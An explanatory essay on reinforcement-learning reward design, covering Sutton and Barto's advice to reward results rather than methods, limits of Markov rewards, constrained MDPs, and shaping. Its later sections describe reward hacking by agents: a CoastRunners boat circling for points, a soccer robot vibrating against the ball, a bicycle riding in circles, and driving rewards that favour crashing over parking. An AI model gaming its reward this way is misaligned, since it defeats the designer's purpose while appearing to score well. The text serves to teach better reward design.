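# Reward as a statement of what to achieve, not how to achieve it

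## What does a reward tell a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical score as it can. Researchers call the system the agent and the score the reward. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. The name "reinforcement learning" comes from experimental psychology. Andrew Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a short introduction to the field, that psychologists use "reinforcement" to mean an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat the response it has just made. Engineers have since applied the idea to board games, robots and language models.

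In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise that designers should reward the result they want and keep their ideas about how to achieve it out of the reward. Stating this advice precisely requires a few definitions.

### State, action and reward

Suppose an agent plays X in tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) against an opponent who sometimes blunders. The agent receives the *state*, which is the position on the board, and picks an *action*, which is an empty square to mark. The opponent then moves, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. This repeats until somebody wins or the board fills up. A complete game is an *episode*. The designer gives a reward of 1 for three Xs in a row and 0 for everything else, so a draw counts as no better than a loss.

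The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing: for every state, it assigns a probability to each available action. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come. Later rewards usually count for less, so the return after step $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a win on the agent's third move is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ from the opening position, and a win on its fifth move is worth $0.9^4$, about 0.66. Discounting therefore favours quick wins. At $\gamma = 1$ the two wins are worth the same, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the very next reward counts.

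No move before the last one pays anything in this game, so the agent needs some way of telling a promising position from a hopeless one while play is still going on. The *value function* does that job. It is an estimate of the return to expect from each state if the agent keeps to its policy. With $\gamma = 1$ and the rewards above, the value of a position is simply the chance of winning from it. The agent does not know these chances, but it can guess 0.5 everywhere and correct the guesses as it plays, using a rule that Barto gives in this form:

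$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent has just left, $s'$ is the state it has reached, $r$ is the reward it got on the way, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. In this example, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 1. The agent completes a row from a position valued at 0.5, receives a reward of 1, and the game ends. A finished game has value 0 because no more rewards follow it, so the position's value rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. In a later game the agent reaches this position from an earlier one, also valued at 0.5. It gets no reward for that move, but the earlier position's value still rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.5) = 0.505. Over many games the effect of a win spreads back towards the opening.

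A table can hold a value for every position in tic-tac-toe. Backgammon has roughly $10^{20}$ positions, too many for a table, so Gerald Tesauro's program of the early 1990s used a neural network to estimate their values.

### A grade, not a correction

A reward is an odd way to tell a machine what to do, compared with more familiar ways.

An instruction names the behaviour in words. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a paper on the many forms of human guidance, treats an instruction to a robot as standing for all the movements consistent with it, and a key difficulty is learning which movements those are. In a demonstration, a person does the task and the machine imitates them. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), researchers generally assume that the demonstration is the best possible by the person's own standards. A correction improves on something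 the machine did imperfectly, for instance when somebody pushes a robot into the right position. Supervised learning, the most widely studied kind of machine learning, also works from right answers, with each training example pairing a situation with the response the system should have given.

All of these carry information about the right behaviour, whereas a reward only grades what the agent did. According to Barto, a reward does not directly indicate which action is best or how the agent should change. If the tic-tac-toe agent opens in a corner and loses on the opponent's fourth move, the final reward of 0 identifies neither the mistake nor the better move. A single reward does not even show whether an action was good. A reward of 5 is good if the other actions would give 1 but bad if they would give 10, and the agent can only find out by trying them.

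So the agent has to explore, which takes time and produces a lot of bad play. It also has to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions that may have contributed to it, which researchers since Marvin Minsky in 1961 have called the credit-assignment problem. The benefit is that anyone who can recognise success can write the reward, even if they don't know how to achieve it. A person who plays chess badly can still see who won. And because nobody has told the agent which moves to make, it may find moves that nobody had thought of. The same search can also find easy ways to score that the designer overlooked, and these cause most of the problems with rewards.

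Barto notes that the reward signal can mark only success, mark only failure, or evaluate behaviour from moment to moment, and that it can combine several criteria in a weighted sum. Different reward schemes can also express the same goal. In a classic exercise, the agent moves a cart to keep a hinged pole upright. The designer can give a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, or give −1 when it falls and discount future rewards. Either way, the agent does best by keeping the pole up as long as possible.

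### What to achieve, not how

Sutton and Barto give this advice in section 3.2 of the textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They first state the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) places this hypothesis at the centre of current theory, but not everyone accepts it. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate argue that a single reward of the usual kind, which depends only on the current step, cannot express certain classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where the designer wants to avoid risk. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues look for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. According to *The syntax and semantics of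 goals* (2026), they conclude that preferences among policies must obey the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk, plus a fifth about time. The fifth requires, roughly, that putting the same extra step in front of two outcomes shrinks the difference between them by the discount factor. The advice about what to reward doesn't require the hypothesis to hold for every goal, only that a numerical reward can express the goal at hand, as it can for winning at chess.

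A learning agent will maximise whatever the designer rewards, so the designer has to choose rewards that can be high only if the agent achieves the goal. Sutton and Barto therefore conclude that the reward is "not the place to impart to the agent prior knowledge" about how to do the task. It should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

Their example is a chess-playing agent. The designer should reward it only for winning, not for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If the designer also rewards subgoals, the agent might find a way to reach them without winning, for instance by taking pieces even when doing so loses the game.

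A made-up example shows how easily this could happen. Chess players traditionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus 0.1 for every point of captured material, with no discounting. An agent that takes the queen, both rooks and both knights but is then checkmated collects 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 it would collect by taking a single pawn and giving checkmate on the fourth move.

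A smaller bonus reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At 0.01 a point, capturing the opponent's entire army earns 0.39, which can't make up for a loss. But a plan that captures everything still earns 0.38 more than a plan that captures one pawn. Since the gap between winning and losing is 2, the agent would, leaving draws aside, give up as much as 19 percentage points of winning chance to get the pieces.

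None of this means that knowledge about captured pieces is worthless, or that the agent should start without it. Sutton and Barto deal with that in a footnote: better places for such knowledge are the initial policy, the initial value function, or influences on these. Tic-tac-toe shows the difference. Suppose the designer believes that the centre square is strong. She can start every position in which X holds the centre at a value of 0.7 instead of 0.5. The agent will then favour the centre at first, and if the belief turns out to be wrong against this particular opponent, the updates will pull the number back down as the games come in. If she pays 0.2 for taking the centre instead, no amount of play will correct her, because the payment is now part of the task. A value is an estimate, and experience can overrule it. A reward defines what the estimates are about. (The correction does depend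 on the agent visiting the positions in question often enough, which in a large game is not a given.)

On this view, a subgoal is a state of high value. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* describes the usual practice similarly, with highly rewarding states as end goals and states of high expected return as subgoals. A chess agent with accurate values would rate capturing a queen highly when the capture makes a win more likely, and would avoid the capture when it leads into a trap.

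The advice predates most of the systems it now applies to. The first edition of the textbook, from 1998, already has the passage almost word for word, including the chess example and the footnote about where prior knowledge should go. The second edition, from 2018, puts the reward hypothesis before the passage and adds a reference to section 17.4, on the design of reward signals. Little else has changed, except that a later printing replaces "the robot" with "the agent" as what the designer communicates with.

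### Outcomes, shaping and proxies

An *outcome reward* depends only on the result, like the 1, −1 or 0 that a game-playing agent gets for a win, a loss or a draw. Outcome rewards are often *sparse*, meaning zero almost everywhere. An agent that receives no reward cannot update its policy, as *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out, and it keeps acting at random until it finds one by chance. To speed up learning, designers add a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for progress, such as a small bonus each time a robot in a maze gets nearer to the exit.

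A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of what she wants. One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans around an office and earns 1 for each. If what the office manager wants is a tidy office, the number of cans is a proxy for it. *Reward hacking* is earning high reward in a way that fails the designer's purpose. The can-collecting robot would be doing it if it tipped its bin out on the floor and picked the same cans up again. (The 1998 edition paid only for confirmed empties, presumably to protect people's drinks.)

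### Where the advice is open to doubt

The advice looks easy to follow in chess, because a game ends in a result that everybody accepts and a short program can check. Sutton and Barto's other examples are less clear-cut. Walking robots earn reward in proportion to their forward motion, and a robot arm earns 1 for each object it puts in place but loses a little whenever it moves jerkily. The arm's owner may want smooth movement for its own sake, or may believe that it helps the arm place objects well. We can't tell which from the reward values. This raises the question of whether a designer can separate what she wants from how she expects to get it.

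Another question is whether rewarding the method does the harm that Sutton and Barto fear. They say only that it might in chess, and the arithmetic above shows only that a bad outcome is possible if the numbers are chosen carelessly. Rewarding only wins has a drawback too, because a beginner who never wins a game learns almost nothing from that reward. This is why so many designers reward progress anyway.

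Rewarding only an outcome, with no hint of a method, is not always safe, because the reward can still leave out something the designer wanted. In one of the textbook's exercises, a designer gives a robot a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting. She later notices that the robot is not getting any better at escaping. Every escape earns the same total reward, however long it takes, so the robot has no reason to hurry. The usual repair is a penalty of 1 for every step the robot spends in the maze. This works if the designer has noticed the omission and the robot can stop the penalties only by getting out. The textbook's framework assumes the second condition, since it places the calculation of the reward outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it at will.

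## How can a designer tell the result from the method?

To follow Sutton and Barto's advice, a designer must be able to separate what she wants achieved from how she expects the agent to achieve it. For each feature she wants, she can ask whether she would still want it if it did not help achieve the result. If so, it is part of the goal and belongs in the reward. If not, it is a guess about how to reach the goal, and she can put it into the agent's starting values, where experience can correct it.

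### Pieces, steps and jerks

Capturing pieces in chess is usually part of the method. If taking a queen stopped improving the chances of winning, a designer who wants a winning program would no longer care about taking queens. But this depends on what the designer wants. A company that sells a chess app to children might want plenty of captures because children enjoy them, even if the program wins less often. For that company, captures are part of the result, and it can reasonably reward them.

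The textbook's maze exercise shows the opposite mistake, leaving out part of the desired result. A reward of 1 for any escape, however slow, describes no method, but it omits the designer's wish for a quick escape. The usual fix, a penalty of 1 for each step, passes the test because she would want the robot out sooner even if speed didn't improve its chances of escaping.

Another designer might use the same penalty only as a hint. She doesn't mind how long the robot takes, but she expects the penalty to drive it into corridors it hasn't tried. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) credits the researcher Jonathan Sorg with distinguishing between using reward to define the task and using it to leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn the task, though the agent receives a single number in both cases.

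Even a goal like escaping quickly is easy to misstate. Suppose the safe route out of the maze takes ten steps, but there is a pit three steps from the start, and falling in ends the episode. With a penalty of 1 per step, the pit gives a return of −3 and the ten-step escape gives −10, so the best policy is to jump into the pit. Discounting avoids this. If escape earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0 and γ is 0.9, a ten-step escape is worth $0.9^9$, about 0.39, and the pit is worth 0. But the discount factor also determines how much risk the robot should take to save time. A route that leads out in three steps half the time, and into the pit the other half, is worth 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405, slightly more than the certain escape. If the designer wouldn't want the robot to take that gamble, this reward and discount factor still don't express what she wants.

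The robot arm that loses reward for jerky motion is the hardest of the textbook's cases. Sutton and Barto write that "we want to learn movements that are fast and smooth", so they seem to count smoothness as part of the goal. To apply the test, imagine a gripper that never drops anything, however violently the arm moves. An owner whose arm works next to people would still want smooth motion if he didn't want to startle them.

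An owner who worries only about dropped objects doesn't need a penalty for jerky movement, because the arm already loses the reward of 1 it would have earned for each object it drops. If jerking causes drops, the agent can learn from those lost rewards to move smoothly. If it doesn't, the penalty slows the arm down for no benefit, and the agent can't remove the penalty by gaining more experience.

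A third owner wants smooth motion because jerking wears out the gears. For her, smoothness is a means to something the reward leaves out. She could in principle reward the agent for the life of the gears, but gears take years to wear out and training can't wait that long, so she rewards smoothness as a proxy. The test gives no clear answer here until she says which results she is counting, since even winning at chess may only be a means to prize money. It helps to ask whether the reward already covers what the feature is supposed to bring about. If it does, the feature is a hint. If it doesn't, the feature is either a separate wish or a proxy for one, and the designer has to account for it somewhere.

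### A price or a limit

If the owner does want smooth motion for its own sake, one way to specify it is to subtract reward for jerkiness. In a made-up example, the arm earns 1 for each object it places. Moving fast, it places 10 objects a minute with 8 units of jerk. Moving gently, it places 6 with 2 units of jerk. If she subtracts 0.5 for each unit of jerk, the fast style earns 6 a minute and the gentle style 5, so the arm learns to move fast. If she subtracts 1, the fast style earns 2 and the gentle style 4, so the arm learns to move gently.

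Then somebody fits a better gripper, and the fast style places 14 objects a minute. It now earns 6 against the other style's 4, so the arm goes back to jerking. With a penalty, a large enough gain in output always justifies more jerk. That is right if she thinks of jerk as a running cost, like electricity, but wrong if she meant to set a limit on it.

The alternative is to set a limit. The standard mathematical model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *constrained* MDP has several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to keep above set thresholds. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) writes the problem as

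$$\max_\pi V^\pi(r_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(r_i) \ge \theta_i,\quad i = 1,\dots,n$$

where $V^\pi(r_i)$ is the expected total of reward $r_i$ under policy $\pi$, and $\theta_i$ is its threshold. For the arm, $r_0$ counts objects, $r_1$ is minus the jerk, and the owner might allow an average of 4 units of jerk a minute. Moving fast all the time now breaks the limit, however good the gripper is. When output and smoothness conflict, output gives way until the arm meets the limit. Below the limit smoothness counts for nothing, so the arm has no reason to be any gentler than it must.

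A designer can also put the limit on the result. One of Szepesvári's examples is a robot that must maintain a certain success rate while running cheaply and smoothly.

Moving gently all the time uses only 2 of the 4 permitted units of jerk, so the best policy under the arm's limit is to move fast in a randomly chosen third of its minutes. The arm's average jerk is then (8 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4, and with the old gripper it places (10 + 6 + 6)/3, or about 7.3, objects a minute. Because the limit applies only to the average, the arm can jerk at 8, twice the limit, during the fast minutes. If the owner meant "never above 4", she has to set the limit for each minute separately.

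No fixed penalty on jerk singles out this policy. At a penalty of 2/3 per unit of jerk, both styles earn about 4.67, so every mixture of them ties for best, including moving fast all the time. At any other penalty, one style earns more than the other. Szepesvári makes the general argument with a two-state example. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but some constrained MDPs do not, so no fixed penalty can reliably replace the limit. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained problems in a larger class of goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, and shows that a fixed reward on states and actions cannot, in general, express these goals.

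A training algorithm can avoid the problem by raising the penalty during training while the arm is over the limit and lowering it while the arm is under. The penalty has to adjust faster than the policy. When Szepesvári reversed the two speeds in a small simulation, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. He concedes that many customers and engineers won't accept a machine that makes random choices, since its decisions are hard to explain or to hold anyone accountable for. But requiring a policy without randomness makes the problem harder. Even checking whether any such policy can meet the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

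### Tasks that no reward picks out

No fixed reward singles out the random mixture of fast and gentle minutes as the best behaviour. Abel and colleagues looked for other such cases using *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). In their set-up, a designer wants a reward that gets a learner to do a task. The designer can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of description, some tasks have no Markov reward.

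Their simplest telling example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. A robot, for instance, might walk back and forth between two doors and either knock or ring the bell at each one. The designer wants it to knock at one door and ring at the other, and doesn't mind which door gets which.

$K_1$ is the total discounted reward that the robot collects at door 1 if it always knocks there, and $R_1$ is the total if it always rings. $K_2$ and $R_2$ are the same totals for door 2. The two wanted policies earn $K_1 + R_2$ and $R_1 + K_2$, and the two unwanted ones earn $K_1 + K_2$ and $R_1 + R_2$. Each pair adds up to $K_1 + R_1 + K_2 + R_2$. So if each wanted policy earns the maximum, $M$, the unwanted pair also adds up to $2M$. Neither unwanted policy can earn more than $M$, so each earns exactly $M$, and the robot gets as much reward for knocking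 at both doors as for following a wanted policy.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact rule for when a Markovian reward can express a task that a designer describes as a set of optimal policies. The designer must be able to list the permitted actions for each state so that the acceptable policies are exactly those that follow the lists. "Always go in the same direction" fails on a grid because the lists would have to permit all four directions in every square, which would also permit zigzagging. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability fails because lists that permit all three moves also permit playing rock every time.

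Abel and colleagues tested how common such cases are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Alice has to know Bob's environment to use it, and two environments can each have a suitable reward even when no single reward works in both.

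Random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people want, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into this problem. The examples above also describe ways of acting more than results. Bowling and colleagues object that if a goal is defined by the behaviour that achieves it, the agent has little left to work out beyond carrying that behaviour out. A designer who follows Sutton and Barto would not normally start from a list of acceptable policies, because such a list mostly describes how to act. She would run into the problem when she wants a particular way of acting for its own sake.

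### Conditions on the designer's preferences

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences among histories, that is, among records of everything that happened, and among gambles over histories. A Markov reward can reproduce these preferences exactly when they meet the theorem's five conditions, the first four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- *Completeness.* Given any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
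- *Transitivity.* If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- *Independence.* If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference.* The same first step shrinks her preference between A and B by a discount factor, which may differ from step to step.

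The utility of a history then takes the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is the first step and $h$ is everything after it. The first four conditions already guarantee a reward of a sort, because the designer can pay the agent at each step for the change in the utility of the history so far. But to compute that payment she may need to remember the whole history. The fifth condition makes the memory unnecessary.

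The door-knocking task breaks the fifth condition, which allows an earlier step to weaken or remove the designer's preference between knocking and ringing, but never to reverse it. She wants the robot to ring if it has just knocked, and to knock if it has just rung.

The limit on jerk breaks independence. The arm's owner allows an average of at most 4 units of jerk a minute, so she prefers the gentle style to the fast one, which exceeds the limit. If a coin flip decides each minute whether the arm works or stands still, the gentle style averages 3 objects and 1 unit of jerk, and the fast style averages 5 objects and 4 units, which is within the limit. She now prefers the fast style, even though the same coin flip applies to both styles. A stricter owner, who would accept no chance of an injury however much the arm produced, breaks continuity, because no gamble that includes an injury is as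 good as the safe option.

Neither owner sounds confused. Bowling and colleagues don't declare the reward hypothesis true or false, so a reader can accept the mathematics and still think that some reasonable goals break the conditions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, take roughly this view. (David Abel is also an author of the two papers just discussed, so the dispute isn't really between rival camps.)

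*Three Dogmas* objects mainly to completeness. Some philosophers hold that certain values, such as happiness and justice, cannot be ranked against each other, which is different from being equally good. The paper also gives the everyday example of a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Someone may have no common scale for the two, but if she writes a reward function that covers both, she ranks them. The paper also objects that independence rules out some reasonable attitudes to risk. It still recommends that researchers keep using rewards, but that they know what the five conditions commit them to and stay open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints or logical formulas.

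### Adding memory to the state

In many of these examples, defenders of the hypothesis can fairly reply that the designer left relevant information out of the state. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove's *Rewarding Behaviors* discusses a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it. A delivery looks the same whether or not anyone asked, so a reward based only on the robot's current surroundings would be the same in both cases. An ordinary Markov reward works if the state also records whether a request is outstanding.

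The same fix works for the doors. Once the state includes what the robot did at the previous door, the designer can reward it for taking the other action. On the grid, she can add the robot's first direction to the state and reward it for keeping to that direction. Bowling and colleagues credit *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) with a simple procedure for constructing richer states, which resolves the two-action case.

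Memory also helps with some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe a game in which the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the two chance results are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. A designer who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the second policy, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward. If the state includes that reward, she can reward the opposite choice directly. This works in this one game, but a general dislike of variance is harder to express, because variance depends on the spread of totals across many runs, and adding up rewards within each run cannot measure it.

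Bacchus and colleagues say that building the richer state by hand is often difficult, so they let the designer write the rewarded behaviour as a formula in a logic of past events, and an algorithm adds the history that the formula needs. *Reward Machines* (2020) does something similar by attaching a small machine with its own internal state to the environment. One such machine gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches an office, but ends the episode with no reward if the agent breaks a decoration on the way. This works for any pattern that a fixed amount of memory can recognise, but it would not work for a reward that depends on whether a robot has rung more often than it has knocked, because over an unlimited time the count can grow without end.

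Adding memory to the state also gives the agent more to learn. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the past can multiply the number of states by $2^{20}$, more than a million, and the agent has to learn what to do in the ones it meets. No amount of added information makes an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors the only optimal policy, turns a limit on an average into a penalty, or gives the designer a way to rank two things they can't compare.

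None of this matters much for winning at chess, because the final position and the rules determine the reward. A household robot's reward is harder to specify, even if its owner's preferences meet all five conditions. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that turns such preferences into a reward, but the owner has to supply them. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier complaint by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to assign a meaningful penalty to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. The owner would have to say, for instance, what chance of a scuffed wall she would accept in return for a clean kitchen, and she has probably never thought about it.

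## What goes wrong when a reward describes a method?

Suppose a designer rewards an agent for reaching a goal, but the agent learns too slowly. She adds a bonus for something that usually leads to the goal. If the bonus is large enough, the agent may earn the most reward by collecting it forever and never reaching the goal.

### A loop that pays better than the goal

An agent starts in state A, from which it can only move to B. From B it can go back to A or enter the goal G, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9. With this reward alone, the agent does best by going straight to G, for a return of 0.9. The designer knows that the agent must pass through B to reach G, so she adds a bonus of $b$ for each move from A to B.

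Going to the goal is now worth $b + 0.9$. But the agent can also turn round at B, go back to A and collect the bonus again. If it does this forever, it receives $b$ on its first move, its third, its fifth and so on, which adds up to

$$b + 0.81\,b + 0.81^2\,b + \cdots = \frac{b}{1 - 0.81} = \frac{b}{0.19}$$

When $b$ exceeds about 0.211, looping is worth more than going to the goal. At $b = 0.5$, looping is worth 2.63 and going to the goal only 1.4, so an agent that learns perfectly will never enter G. At $b = 0.2$, looping is worth 1.05 and going to the goal 1.1, so the bonus does no harm.

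In general, the threshold is $(1 - \gamma^2)/\gamma$, which shrinks as the agent looks further ahead and is about 0.02 when γ is 0.99. A designer who tests a bonus of 0.1 at γ = 0.9 will see the agent go to the goal. If she later raises γ to 0.99 to make the agent plan further ahead, the loop becomes worth 5.03 and the goal 1.09.

### Bicycles, footballs and boats

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target, which was 1,000 metres away according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In the first experiments, the bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the explanation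 that Randløv and Alstrøm had rewarded the agent for driving towards the target but had not punished it for driving away. The agent therefore earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the target and lost none on the other half.

Klassen reduces the problem to a bicycle on a line of four positions with the goal at the end. Each move along the line earns −1, and entering the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each forward move along the line, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can always earn 1 more by delaying the goal for another round trip, even if the reward for the goal is a million instead of 100.

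*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a robot soccer player that was rewarded for touching the ball because its designers reasoned that possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, so that it touched the ball as often as possible.

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and no direct reward for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along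 the course, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

The boat's reward had a deeper fault than the bonus in the three-state example, because the score was a proxy for the race that replaced the goal entirely. Without its bonus, the three-state example is still a sound task, since G still gives a reward of 1. If OpenAI had removed the points for targets, the agent would have had little or nothing to learn from, because finishing the race earned no reward.

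### An arm that wouldn't let go

An agent can also reach a subgoal once and stay there. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When they rewarded only the finished stack, the arm failed to learn the task, because random movements almost never stack one brick on another. So they rewarded the stages as well:

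| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

In the fullest version, the reward also rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the arm carried that brick towards the second.

Popov and colleagues ran into several unexpected failures while designing these rewards. In one, the arm learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. It received the rewards for reaching and grasping with any grip that lifted the brick, so until it had stacked a brick, the rewards didn't favor a grip that worked for stacking.

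In another, the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because it would lose the reward for grasping before it received the reward for stacking. Suppose 100 steps remain, and letting go and settling the brick takes 5 steps without reward. Holding on earns 100 × 0.25 = 25. Stacking earns 95 × 1 = 95 if the reward of 1 continues for as long as the bricks stay stacked, as it must have done for the best arms to collect more than 100 in 150 steps. With these numbers and no discounting, the best policy is to stack, but an arm that has never completed a stack has only ever lost reward by letting go. The bonus therefore stops the agent from finding a best policy that may be right, whereas in the three-state loop the best policy is itself wrong and more learning makes things worse.

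The arm also learned to flip the brick over. Popov and colleagues had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and tipping the brick presumably raised that point enough to count as a lift. This was a measurement error that a designer could also make when rewarding a finished stack.

### Good habits, bad rules

A designer's belief about the best method may also be wrong, or right only most of the time. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, nearly all of them in simulation or in games. They were confident that 13 used shaping rewards and thought another 2 arguably did. The designers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or keeping their distance from other vehicles, and one penalised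 changing lanes.

These habits are mostly sensible, but in some situations they lead to bad driving. For example, the penalty for changing lanes still applies when a pedestrian at the roadside is behaving unpredictably and the car ought to move over. Because the penalty is part of the reward, more experience won't remove it.

Jaritz and colleagues, whose work is among the 19, trained cars in a racing game and rewarded them for staying in the centre of the track. They reported that the cars did not find the best racing lines, partly because a car "will always try to remain in the track center". Knox and colleagues point out that a bonus like this can speed up learning but lower the best performance the agent can reach. They consider this perhaps worse than an obvious disaster, because the designer sees the faster learning and may not realise that the bonus limits performance.

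### The price of a crash

Bad weights can spoil a reward even when every term in it is a result the designer wants. Suppose a car gets 10 points for each kilometre towards its destination and loses 40 if it crashes. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 40 = 10. A car that never leaves its parking space scores 0, so crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues made the same comparison for published rewards. They studied 10 of the 19 papers closely, usually with help from the original researchers, and could estimate the returns for 9. In 7 of the 9, a drive that ended in a crash halfway earned more than leaving the car parked. (They left out discounting, although nearly all of the papers had used it in training.)

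Ranking the outcomes correctly isn't enough, because the size of the penalty also determines how much risk is acceptable. In the made-up example, a penalty of 100 ranks the parked car above the crash, but a car that crashes once every 10 kilometres still breaks even, since it earns 100 between crashes and loses 100 at each one. To make driving worthwhile only with fewer than one crash in 100,000 kilometres, the designer has to set the penalty at a million.

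By this measure, even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 does. One of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The human figures are also rough, but they are good enough to establish a gap this large.

A small crash penalty might help a car early in training, but if it stayed small it would be far too lenient once the car had learned to drive. A beginner crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a penalty of a million, it may learn to stay parked and never get any practice. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting the car with a better policy or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

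They also warn against counting the same result twice. A designer who penalises a car for both collisions and repair bills counts the same damage twice, and she may not notice how the two penalties add up.

Knox and colleagues see an important difference between giving a result the wrong weight and giving a bonus for a method. A designer who wants both safety and low fuel costs should be willing to trade some of one for some of the other, and with correct weights the agent's trades leave her better off overall. But if the agent gives up safety to earn a bonus for staying in the centre of the lane, the designer gets nothing she wanted in return.

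*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of possible behaviours agrees with a person's own ranking. The measure can mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they really believe. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers working on driving were still paying too little attention to reward design.

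### How experts choose the numbers

Most designers arrive at a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. The same was true of all eight driving papers whose designers described their process to Knox and colleagues.

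Trial and error catches spectacular failures. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loops in the driving papers, and they suggest that the designers had noticed and removed any that occurred. Subtler faults are harder to catch by watching the agent.

Booth and colleagues observed 30 people at work to see what reward designers do. The participants came from four American research universities, more than half were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it isn't hungry.

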